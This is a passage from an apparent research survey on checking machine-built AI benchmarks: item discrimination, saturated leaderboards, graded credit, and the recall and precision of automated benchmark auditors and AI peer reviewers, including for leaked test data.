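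Those questions were fairly easy. The panel's average pass rate was between 81% and 86% for each of the six main designers. Average discrimination ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, and between 7% and 12.3% of each designer's questions had negative discrimination, meaning weaker models tended to do better on them.

Some of those negative values are probably due to chance. If nine of ten models pass a question, its discrimination depends on which one failed. One mistake by a strong model is enough to make it negative, even if the question is sound.

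A human audit was too small to determine how well the automatic checks identified bad questions. Two people rated 146 questions, and at least one rater found a fatal flaw in 5 of the 146. Designers with more automatic rejections tended to have more of these flawed questions, with a correlation of 0.46, but the confidence interval ran from −0.57 to 1.

Zheng and colleagues also compared how each generated set ranked the models with a reference ranking of the same models, and agreement varied sharply between subjects. A reviewer could use this test on a new benchmark if the solvers already have a trusted ranking for the same skill, but disagreement might also mean that the benchmark measures something different.

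*Embodied-BenchForge* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 11 solvers on six machine-built benchmarks about robots, cars and drones, with 10,000 questions in each benchmark. The system that builds the benchmarks first checks each item's evidence, answer and scoring. It then tests whether a model can answer without the image, and runs a panel of models on the items that remain.

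The paper counts an item as highly discriminating if its discrimination parameter, a, is at least 0.7, so that one standard deviation of extra ability roughly doubles the odds of passing. About 42.5% of the items meet this standard. To test how much that figure depends on the choice of solvers, the paper refits the model 1,000 times, each time on 11 solvers drawn at random with replacement. The published figure is near the top of the resulting 95% interval, 31.3% to 43.7%. A typical draw contains only about seven different solvers, so the interval shows how sensitive the estimate is to a small panel. The paper marks some figures in this analysis as estimates that still need verification.

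An item gets a "ReverseRisk" flag if its discrimination parameter, a, is negative or if success on it correlates negatively with the solver's score on the other items. The flag triggers a review of the item's answer, scoring, evidence and wording, but does not change the benchmark score. In the silent-bug benchmark, the flag could reveal a grader that rejects the strongest solver's unusual but correct patches, or a leaked file that only a weak solver happened to open.

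This check is necessary because the item information formula squares a, so an item with a = −2 adds as much information as one with a = 2. An analyst who knows that an item is reversed can correct for it, but an ordinary benchmark score only counts passes, so a reversed item tends to favor the weaker solver. In *Embodied-BenchForge*, the fitted values of a ranged from −2.60 to 2.62.

Jiang and colleagues also measured what each check contributed, using requests for 1,000 questions about drone images:

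| Version of the process | Valid items | Highly discriminating items |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 93.7% | 49.4% |
| Without the item response analysis | 81.1% | 36.7% |
| Without the test that withholds images | 73.5% | 37.2% |
| Inspection only at the end | 10.4% | 14.6% |

The item response analysis appears to help, but if the same solvers were used to select the items and measure their discrimination, part of the improvement is automatic. Results from held-out solvers would be a fairer test. In the last row, if both percentages refer to the same items, at least 4% of them separated the solvers strongly even though they were invalid.

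The system also produced 220 interactive household tasks, and these show a floor effect. Three of the 11 solvers completed none of the tasks, so success rate can't rank those three, although their accuracy on questions about what happened during the tasks ranged from 22.7% to 55.9%. At the top, GPT-5.5 completed 83.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 77.7%. That gap is only about 1.4 standard errors if their outcomes are independent. It would take a paired analysis to show whether the gap is real.

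### When pass/fail scores stop ranking

Large public benchmarks written by people also have difficulty separating top solvers. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* grouped the agents on three leaderboards into tiers, starting a new tier only when an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the tier above. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix faults in real software, the top ten agents in September 2026 were within 3.6 points of each other and formed a single tier. The significance test had 80% power to detect a gap of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between neighbouring agents was 1.4 points.

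The ten agents together left about 9% of the tasks unsolved, so this isn't a simple ceiling effect. Individual agents had even more room to improve, since the top ten each solved only 76% to 80% of the tasks in April 2026.

Errors in the grader add to the uncertainty. Stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. This rate varied between agents by about two points, while the scores of agents next to each other in the ranking typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Applying the stronger tests reversed 8 of 18 adjacent pairs. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of adjacent agents was mostly noise. The stronger tests did help identify the leading group, narrowing it from 23 agents to five.

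Pass/fail scoring can also discard differences that the tasks did measure. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests with numerical scores. These scores separate the top ten models into three tiers (the evidence from 40 contests is solid for at least two). With the median human contestant's score as the pass mark, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten became one tier. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the newest models into two tiers, but 89% of the older models then passed none of the contests.

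The paper's remedy is graded credit. If J is a measured quantity such as running time, the score of a valid answer is:

s = min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

Suppose a database query takes 80 seconds at first and 20 seconds with the reference solution. A solver that also reaches 20 seconds scores 1, and one that reaches 5 seconds scores 2. With a pass mark of 20 seconds, both would get the same result. In a small rerun of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, three models passed every run of one optimisation task, but Claude Opus 5's median speed-up was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the other two.

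Graded credit helps only if the task has a meaningful quantity to grade. The researchers found such a quantity in 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and in none of the tasks they sampled from three other benchmarks. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring separated the top ten into four tiers, while graded scoring separated them into three.

Task 1 of the silent-bug benchmark measures the classifier's accuracy, but extra credit for exceeding the reference solution's 90% would make little sense. Every correct repair should reach about the same accuracy, so a much higher result would more likely reflect chance or a broken rule than a better repair. To separate methods, such a benchmark needs more bugs or harder ones.

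### Regression tests and safety checks

A saturated benchmark can still be useful as a regression test, when a developer only wants to know whether an update has broken something. If the old version of an agent passes 98% of the tasks, about 135 tasks are enough to detect a fall to 90% with 80% power, even without pairing. A high starting score is an advantage for this purpose, so a reviewer should not reject the benchmark because good solvers all pass.

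But a broken agent must still be able to fail the tasks. If a null agent passes a task, a developer can't use that task to detect that an update has stopped their agent from working. The developer can check the tasks by disabling one of the agent's tools and confirming that the score falls.

An unchanged score also doesn't prove that nothing changed. If both versions pass 98 of 100 tasks, a drop of up to about four points remains plausible. The 2026 paper on disposition drift adapts a more careful method from earlier work on changes in output quality. It compares the versions on the same questions, and compares two samples from one unchanged model to measure the difference that noise alone produces. The researchers decide in advance the largest change that would still count as equivalent, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. That last step matters because a test with too few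 tasks will often find no significant difference even when the versions differ.

Safety checks need a different calculation when the aim is to show that failures are rare rather than to rank models. If a model refuses all of n independent harmful requests in a sound test, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n. With 300 requests, the limit is 1%. With ten, an exact calculation gives 26%, so a perfect score is weak evidence of safety. The limit applies only to requests like those in the test and assumes that the grader recognises every failure.

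A test of dangerous capabilities is much less useful once models saturate it. A low score can suggest that a model lacks the capability, but a maximum score doesn't show how far its ability extends beyond the test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined whether the full records of successful attempts could help measure that ability. A judge model compared how different models had solved the same easy tasks, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict the models' ability on harder ones. For 16 models, the squared prediction error was 5.3 times lower than with the saturated scores alone.

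The method was less reliable in other periods. In mathematics and science, it did not improve on the saturated scores in four of the ten half-year periods tested. Predictions calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a safety check, an underestimate could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

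## How accurate automated reviewers are

A reviewer agent can miss a real defect, which lowers its recall, or report one that doesn't exist, which lowers its precision. To measure either, researchers need a complete list of the benchmark's defects, which no benchmark of realistic size comes with. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, point out that the experts who could write such a list are usually the people who built the benchmark, and they may have overlooked the defects that matter.

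### Testing a reviewer with an incomplete list

Researchers have used four substitutes for a complete list:

- The benchmark's developers confirm some of the reviewer's own findings. This shows that those defects are real, but a defect the reviewer missed can never get onto the list.
- Experts recheck the tasks without seeing the reviewer's findings, and each correction they make counts as a known defect.
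- Maintainers repair tasks for their own reasons. Wang and colleagues give this evidence the most weight, because the maintainers thought the faults serious enough to fix and weren't trying to test a reviewer.
- Researchers plant defects in sound material. They then know exactly what the reviewer should find, but planted defects may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Measuring a reviewer's precision against an incomplete list of known defects gives a lower bound on its true precision, provided that every listed defect is real and the reviewer's reports are matched to the list correctly. Suppose experts have found five of the eight real defects in the silent-bug benchmark. A reviewer reports six defects, of which four are on the experts' list, one is real but missing from the list, and one is a false alarm. Its measured precision is 4/6, or 67%, while its true precision is 5/6, or 83%.

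Measured recall can be higher or lower than true recall. In this example it is 4/5, or 80%, while true recall is 5/8, or 63%. Measured recall would instead be too low if the experts had mostly missed defects that the reviewer finds easily.

Measuring accuracy also requires deciding whether a reviewer's finding matches a listed defect. BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit, the two reviewers with the most detailed results, both use a language model for this. A finding is a strict match if it identifies the same root cause as the listed defect, and a partial match if it points to the right part of the task without identifying the fault.

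### BenchGuard

BenchGuard, the tool presented in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, reviews each task with a single long prompt. The prompt contains the task's instructions, reference solution, evaluation script and environment settings, and a language model looks for contradictions between them. A program adds some fixed checks, but nothing runs the task. The model works through six steps:

1. Work out what output the instructions require.
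2. Trace the reference solution line by line and compare it with the instructions.
3. Check that the evaluation script measures what the instructions ask for and accepts every valid format.
4. Look for gaps and contradictions in the instructions. A missing detail counts only if a solver could not discover it by opening the files.
5. Look for wrong file paths, missing software and similar faults in the environment.
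6. Merge duplicate findings and write the report. If one repair would remove two findings, they count as one defect.

Each finding cites specific lines and has a severity and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The tool drops findings with a confidence below 0.3. The scores are the model's own guesses, so a confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such findings are real.

BenchGuard was first run on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from fields such as computational biology and geoscience. The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 of the defects it found, and expert reviewers had missed all 12. In one task, the instructions named one data file but the reference solution read another. In another, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the evaluation script looked for the drugs' names, so a solver that followed the instructions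 would fail.

The developers then counted how many of the 12 defects each of five models found separately. Claude Opus 4.6 found 10, the other four models found 7 each, and the five together found 11. When the prompt also included a program written by a solver, Opus 4.6 found 11 and the five together found all 12.

These figures show how much a single model can miss even among defects that BenchGuard is able to find. They are not an independent measure of recall, because the 12 defects came from BenchGuard's own audits and so could not include any that it always misses.

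ScienceAgentBench released a corrected version after checking issues that BenchGuard had flagged. In five published comparisons of the old and new versions, four scores rose by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points and one fell by 1.9. The defects were real, but correcting them changed the overall scores only slightly in these comparisons.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test of recall. Experts had rechecked 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and BenchGuard's developers divided those revisions into 24 issues. The experts worked independently of the tool, although Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, employs several of BenchGuard's developers.

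| Reviewer model | Issues found, strict match | Issues found, including partial matches | Findings on all 50 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 24 (54.2%) | 19 | 66 | $5.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 24 (50.0%) | 21 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 of 24 (45.8%) | 23 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 of 24 (37.5%) | 14 | 43 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 of 24 (33.3%) | 14 | 58 | $3.64 |
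| All five together | 20 of 24 (83.3%) | 23 | 383 | $14.38 |

The 83.3% recall counts an issue as found if any of the five models found it. Reaching it requires someone to read 383 findings, many of them duplicates. At least two models found 15 of the 24 issues, and at least three found 11, which is fewer than Opus 4.6 found alone. Pooling helps because the models miss different defects.

The strict figure also depends on which model is used to judge matches, ranging from 71% to 83%. The five reviewers together found 19 issues with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The developers checked every strict match behind the 83.3% by hand and found no mistakes.

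A second version of BenchGuard gives the same method to a coding agent, which can explore the benchmark's files. On BIXBench, it found 20 of the 24 issues with OpenAI's Codex, as many as the five models combined, and 14 with Anthropic's Claude Code. On ScienceAgentBench, it found seven of the 12 defects with Codex and ten with Claude Code. These lists are too short to show which agent is the better reviewer.

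### How many of BenchGuard's findings are real

On the 17 BIXBench tasks that experts had revised, Opus 4.6 made 31 findings, of which 38.7% strictly matched an expert's revision and 67.7% matched at least partly. These percentages exclude its findings on the other 33 tasks. Those findings matter too, because a reviewer of a new benchmark doesn't know in advance which tasks have defects.

Over all 50 tasks, Opus 4.6 reported 66 defects, and 21 of them (32%) matched a revision at least partly. BenchGuard's developers sorted the other 45 by hand:

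- 22 were complaints about scoring that did not show any effect on a result.
- Seven disputed scientific choices that were defensible.
- Four asked for information that the environment already supplied.
- Seven were fair requests for clarification that had no bearing on the score.
- Five pointed to contradictions that could change the answer, such as an evaluation script that removed the minus sign from a number.

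Adding the last five to the 21 matches gives 26 out of 66, or 39%. This is probably a fairer estimate of how many findings deserve a repair, although the benchmark's developers had not confirmed those five and the tool's own developers sorted the findings. The published 67.7% is still a lower bound for the revised tasks, but not for a whole audit, which includes many tasks with little to find.

Low precision is less of a problem when a person checks the findings, because each finding cites the lines it is about and the person can dismiss most of them quickly. Sorting the 272 unmatched findings from all five models took less than an hour. A loop that acted on every finding without human review would spend much of its time repairing things that weren't broken.

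### Auto Benchmark Audit

Wang and colleagues' system, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses two agents instead of a single prompt. The first, an evidence collector, downloads the benchmark's code, data and paper. It then writes a program that produces a record for each task in a standard format, with the instructions and the locations of the tests, the reference solution and the environment. This lets the same reviewer handle benchmarks stored in different forms, such as a folder of files or a table of questions.

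The second agent, the auditor, opens those files with command-line tools and checks for faults in the instructions, the environment or the evaluation. It can work from the task files alone or also read records of solvers' attempts. It rates severity by judging whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given the instructions, would produce a solution that the tests accept. An issue is minor if they could do so with deliberate effort, and major if no amount of expertise would make up for what is missing or wrong.

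As an independent test, Wang and colleagues compared the auditor's findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had proposed. They left out four tasks with simple fixes to resources or reference solutions and divided the rest into 21 issues. The auditor did not look up the maintainers' changes. It found 14 of the 21 issues by strict matching, or 17 counting partial matches.

| Benchmark | Source of the list | Issues found, strict | Issues found, including partial | Precision, strict | Precision, including partial |
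|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Maintainers' repairs | 14 of 21 (66.7%) | 17 | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| BIXBench | Experts' revisions | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 19 | 50.0% | 71.4% |
| ScienceAgentBench | BenchGuard's confirmed findings | 10 of 12 (83.3%) | 11 | 40.7% | 51.9% |

All three Auto Benchmark Audit results are for Claude Opus 4.6, so they are comparable with BenchGuard's results for that model. On BIXBench, Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 issues to BenchGuard's 13, with higher strict precision (50.0% against 38.7%). On ScienceAgentBench, both found the same number of issues. Auto Benchmark Audit's ability to open files may have helped on BIXBench, but a difference of two issues could easily be due to chance.

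The Terminal-Bench results also show how an incomplete list lowers measured precision. The auditor flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had not repaired. Wang and colleagues checked seven of those tasks by hand and judged that eight of the auditor's 11 findings on them were right. Scored against the maintainers' list, all 11 findings would have counted as false alarms.

Wang and colleagues also checked samples of findings directly, which measures precision without any list. Of 56 major issues from 12 prominent benchmarks, 73% were right by the strict standard and 91% were at least partly right. With only 56 findings, the 95% interval for the 73% is about 60% to 83%. For 30 minor issues, the figures were 63% and 83%. The system's developers organised this check, so the raters may have been inclined to agree with the system.

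For another 25 major issues, all from SWE-bench Verified, strict precision was 92%. The auditor had read solvers' attempts for these, which may have helped, but the tasks were also different. What the auditor reads does affect what it reports. Across seven benchmarks that it audited both ways, only about 53% of the major issues it found with solvers' attempts were also major issues when it read the task files alone.

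In the full audit of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, this time with Claude Opus 4.7, the auditor reported a major issue in 25.7% of tasks. If only 73% of those tasks had one, the share would be about 19%. Even that correction may be too small for some benchmarks. The auditor flagged 115 of the 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards. Each benchmark could have a fault that all its tasks share, or the evidence collector could have made a mistake, since one wrong file location in its program would produce a false alarm on every task.

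*AgentSuite* (2026) introduced COBA (component-based benchmark auditing) and classifies errors by the part of the task where they arise: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, or the scoring rules. COBA combines fixed rules with review by a language model to find errors that only appear when these parts are compared. On widely used agent benchmarks, its results closely matched those of expert reviewers, and it found some issues that are hard to catch by hand.

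An automated reviewer can agree closely with experts and still have poor recall when defects are rare. If 5% of tasks have a defect, a reviewer that approves every task will agree with a perfect expert on 95% of them.

### Why these results say little about leakage

BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit mainly look for wrong answers, unclear instructions and faulty graders. Their recall on those defects does not transfer to leakage or triviality.

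None of BenchGuard's 14 categories is for leaked answers or tasks that are too easy. Of the 24 BIXBench issues, 21 were instructions that left out something a solver needed, and the other three were errors in the reference solution or answer. The 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench include one case of test-data contamination. Only Opus 4.6 found it, even though all five models had a solver's program to help. One case is too few to estimate recall, but it gives no reason to expect the 83.3% would hold for leaks.

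Auto Benchmark Audit comes a little closer, because its evaluation category includes tests that accept trivially wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also list leaked test suites among the problems visible to the auditor in the task files, but they do not report recall for either kind of defect. The severity scale also fits leaks poorly, because five experienced developers could easily produce a passing solution if the proposer's patch for task 1 were in an open folder.

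BenchGuard's method works well when two parts of a task disagree, such as when the instructions name one file and the solution reads another. But a task can also leak when all its parts agree. In the tumour-scan benchmark, the instructions, code and grader can be consistent while the same patients appear on both sides of the split. To find this leak, a reviewer has to work out what a solver could infer from the data, which is a different skill from checking that the parts match.

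### An auditor for leaked test data

The closest measurement for leakage comes from Luo and colleagues, who tested a language model as an auditor of research projects produced by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. For each of four failures, they built 200 examples, half of which contained the failure. The auditor, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered yes or no for one failure at a time. It was given either the paper alone or the paper with the run logs and code.

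| Failure | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Failures found with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Inappropriate choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

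The last column gives the share of sound projects that the auditor wrongly flagged. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so the auditor did little better than chance from the papers alone. Detection of data leakage improved the most, which makes sense because a paper can describe a clean split while the code does something else. A benchmark reviewer that reads only the proposer's description of its data would have the same problem.

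Selecting results by test score also counts as leakage under the definition used here, and the auditor missed a third of those cases even when it had the logs and code. To find one, it has to compare the reported result with every other run in the logs, whereas a bad split may be visible in a few lines of code.

The 83% recall for data leakage may overstate how well the auditor would catch natural leaks. The two systems rarely produced such leaks themselves, so Luo and colleagues planted them. Some were very direct, such as changing the code to include the test set in the training set and editing the logs to match. The auditor also knew which failure to look for, and its instructions explained how to recognise it. A monthly salary column in a task about yearly salaries would probably be harder to find.

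However, Gemini 2.5 Flash is a fairly small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better on the same examples. The experiment also used research papers with their code, not benchmark packages with graders and reference solutions. It therefore gives only a rough idea of how many leaks a current reviewer would find in a machine-proposed benchmark.

### Why most leak warnings may be false

Even a fairly accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms if leaks are rare. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tasks, 50 of which (5%) leak their answers. A reviewer with 80% recall flags 40 of those 50. If it also flags 10% of the 950 sound tasks, it adds 95 false alarms. Only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, are correct.

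In general, if a share π of tasks leak, the reviewer's recall is r and its false-alarm rate is f, then:

share of flags that are correct = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

| Share of tasks with the defect | Recall | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 83% | 22% | 17% |
| 18.5% | 80% | 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 83% | 22% | 79% |

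The rows with 83% recall and 22% false alarms use the rates that Luo and colleagues measured for data leakage. Half the projects in their test set had a leak, and about 79% of the auditor's flags were correct. If only 5% of tasks had leaks, 17% of the same auditor's flags would be correct. A balanced test set works well for measuring recall and false alarms, but it overstates precision for a benchmark where most tasks are sound.

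The 5% is an assumption, since none of these studies measures how often machine-proposed tasks leak. Grading faults appear to be more common. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found 92 disagreements between the graders and human experts in 496 tool-calling tasks, or 18.5%. At that rate, about 64% of the example reviewer's flags would be correct. Its flags could therefore be less reliable for leaks than for grading faults, even if it recognises both equally well.

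How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens to the flagged task. If a task factory discards all 135 flagged tasks, it loses 95 good ones, but the share of leaky tasks falls from 5% to about 1.2%. False alarms are a bigger problem for a ten-task benchmark. If one flag is enough to reject the whole benchmark, and false alarms are independent, a reviewer with a 10% false-alarm rate would reject about 65% of benchmarks that have no leaks. With a 22% false-alarm rate, it would reject about 92% of them.

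A second check on the flagged tasks can remove many of the false alarms. If it also has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, it would confirm 32 of the 40 real leaks and about ten of the 95 false ones. About 77% of the remaining flags would then be correct, but overall recall would fall to 64%. Running the same model again is unlikely to work this well because it may repeat its mistakes. Removing the suspect file and rerunning the solver gives the reviewer new evidence, and this only has to be done for the 135 flagged tasks instead of all 1,000.

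## How automated review compares with human peer review

A reviewer agent that misses a third of the defects may still be useful if human reviewers would miss half of them. Several studies compare automated reviewers with people or test them on work that peer reviewers normally do, but these studies measure three different things.

| Comparison | The reviewer does well if | What this leaves open |
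|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject decisions | It makes the same decisions as a conference committee | Whether the committee was right |
| Known errors | It finds mistakes that researchers planted in a paper | Whether it finds other kinds of mistake |
| Faults in an evaluation | It finds tasks, graders or data that produce misleading scores | How many faults it missed |

The best-known claim that a model reviews as well as people is about deciding whether to accept or reject research papers, while checking a machine-proposed benchmark means looking for faults in an evaluation.

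### Agreement with accept or reject decisions

In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tested how consistent peer-review decisions are by sending a sample of submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected 52% of the papers that the other had accepted, and accepted 17% of those that the other had rejected.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, use these results as the human baseline for the automated reviewer in The AI Scientist, their system for producing research papers. A language model writes five reviews of a paper under the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as area chair, the person who weighs the reviews and decides whether to accept the paper. The researchers compared its decisions with the real ones at ICLR, another large conference. One set of 1,000 papers dates from 2017 to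 2024, so the model may have seen the decisions in training. The other set dates from 2025, after its training data ended.

| Measure | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
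| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The automated reviewer's balanced accuracy is 69%, with a margin of error of four points, so it isn't clearly better than the human committee's 66%. On the 2025 papers, the two are equal. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. For the human committee, those shares are 48% and 83%. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

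The automated reviewer's F1 scores are much higher than the committee's, but accepting many papers tends to raise F1. ICLR accepted about 35% of the papers in the older set. A reviewer that accepted all of them would have an F1 score of 2 × 0.35 / (1 + 0.35) = 0.52, which is higher than the committee's 0.49. By plain accuracy, the automated reviewer did no better than rejecting every paper, since either would match 65% of the decisions in that set. The human figures also come from another conference with a different acceptance rate, which affects both measures.

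The human committee and the automated reviewer tend to make opposite mistakes. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that a second committee accepted, while the automated reviewer would accept about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. Excessive leniency is the more serious fault in a reviewer meant to stop defective benchmarks.

### Why agreement says little about leaks

A committee weighs novelty, importance and clarity as well as soundness, so a leak is one of many reasons to reject a paper. If 20 papers out of 1,000 had leaked test data, an automated reviewer that missed all 20 would lose at most two points of accuracy, which is less than the margin of error of about nine or ten points on the accuracy figures above.

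Scoring automated reviewers by their agreement with human decisions can penalize those that catch leaks. If the committee overlooked a leak and accepted the paper, and an automated reviewer finds the leak and rejects the paper, its rejection counts as an error. A reviewer that agreed with every human decision would accept every leaky benchmark the committee accepted.

Peer reviewers who read only the paper also lack much of the evidence. The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested needed the logs and code to detect data leakage better than chance, and these reviewers see neither.

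Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. They similarly warn that, across the field, a review can be helpful or human-like even when the evaluation behind it is unreliable.

### Finding planted errors in papers

A test with planted errors avoids the problem of noisy decisions. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, and another on the overall quality of papers. They compared three review systems and a single prompt that asks a model to review the whole paper at once. GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview was the best combination in both tests. OpenAIReview is an open-source system that works through a paper passage by passage, comparing each passage with its neighbours and with a running summary of the definitions and claims so far.

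The quality test used papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. The researchers formed groups of strong and weak papers in four ways, based on citations, conference decisions, reviewers' scores and a mixture of these. They then paired strong papers with weak ones and checked which received more comments. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83.0% of pairs, counting ties as half. On average it made about 22 comments on a weak paper and 16 on a strong one.

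This is evidence that the system responds to something related to quality, but the test doesn't measure whether the comments are correct. The groups also come from the extremes, such as award-winning and rejected papers, which are easier to tell apart than two average papers. Agreement was highest (94%) when reviewers' scores defined the groups and lowest (66%) when conference decisions did. The lower figure has a 95% interval of 40% to 89%, so it is compatible with guessing. The number of comments would also barely reflect a leak, which can ruin a whole benchmark but adds only one comment to a list of about 20.

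For the test with planted errors, the researchers altered papers from eight subject areas, including econometrics and genomics. They changed formulas, inserted false claims, broke steps in arguments, and introduced mistakes in the design or analysis of experiments. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the errors, while the same model with the single prompt found 59.8%. The six models tested with OpenAIReview found 83.3% between them, so different models missed different errors, as with BenchGuard.

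Nguyen and colleagues also put OpenAIReview online and collected feedback on 1,360 reviews. Users gave its comments 1.44 positive votes for every negative one. When they explained a negative vote, they most often complained of false alarms and trivial criticisms.

### An audit of twelve reviewers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both missed errors and false alarms on the same papers. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the tested models' training data. They made three altered copies of each paper, usually with four errors in each, and kept one copy unaltered. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant and covered citations, numbers, mathematics and "general issues", such as an abstract that contradicts the main text.

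The twelve reviewers included single models, coding agents and finished products. Some received a one-sentence instruction to write a referee report as if for a journal, while others received a 978-line prompt. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, divides the work between four specialist modules that fetch the cited papers, run code to check the numbers and use algebra software on the equations.

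| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

A model can learn to write in the form of a review without learning to check a paper. OpenReviewer-8B, trained on about 79,000 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, found almost none of the planted errors, even in machine learning, the field it was trained on. It is also a small model, with 8 billion parameters, so the training on human reviews may not be the reason it failed.

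Claude Code worked differently depending on its instructions, although both versions used the same model and could run programs and download papers. In astrophysics, the version with one sentence of instructions read the paper and replied without writing any scripts. The version with detailed instructions wrote and ran 21 longer scripts but never retrieved a cited paper. Skepthical's pipeline requires retrieval, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, requiring retrieval gave no clear advantage. A benchmark reviewer that is allowed to run a null agent or search for duplicate patients may likewise never do so unless the pipeline requires it.

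The unaltered copies show how often the reviewers raised false alarms. On the astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of flags were clearly false for every reviewer except two small open models. The single models with detailed instructions did worse on the machine-learning papers, where 11.5% to 22.7% of their flags were false. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags on general issues.

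These are shares of flags, so they aren't comparable with the shares of sound projects wrongly flagged in the study by Luo and colleagues. An unaltered paper can also contain mistakes of its own. With one sentence of instructions, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on the 15 unaltered machine-learning papers, almost nine per paper, and only 12 were clearly false. A rule that rejected any paper with a flag would reject nearly every paper, even if the flags were accurate.

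The false-alarm rates may be somewhat too low because a model discarded flags that were tentative or open to interpretation before judging the rest. Skepthical's own mathematics module also decided which mathematics flags were false, which may have favored Skepthical. Models judged whether each review had found the planted errors, and a person checked those judgments for only one paper.

Neither this audit nor the test by Nguyen and colleagues included human reviewers, so it is unknown whether the 70.6% and 71.6% are better or worse than human performance. None of the four error types in the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues is leakage. They deliberately left out missing controls and the adequacy of experiments, categories that would include many leaks.

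### ScholarPeer's claim to detect leakage

*ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google in which several agents review a paper together. One summarises the history of the field, one searches for competing methods that the paper left out, and others write critical questions about the paper and answer them. The study states that ScholarPeer detects "fatal flaws like data leakage (training on validation sets)" and lists this as an advantage over DeepReviewer-14B, a model trained to write reviews.

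The evidence for this is thin. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared pairs of reviews and explained its preferences. The researchers summarised those explanations, and the statement about leakage is one line of the summary, with no count of the leaks that ScholarPeer found, missed or wrongly reported. A remark about leakage could contribute to the summary if the model found it convincing, even if the reviewed paper had no leak.

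The judge's main results measure review quality. It rated ScholarPeer's review higher than DeepReviewer-14B's for 90.5% of papers. It also scored each automated review against the strongest points any human reviewer made about the same paper, on a scale where 5 means equal quality and 10 means far better. ScholarPeer averaged 6.12. On a subset of 100 papers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.53 with those of human experts, which supports using it to compare reviews in general. But a review can earn a high score with good advice on missing comparisons while overlooking a leak.

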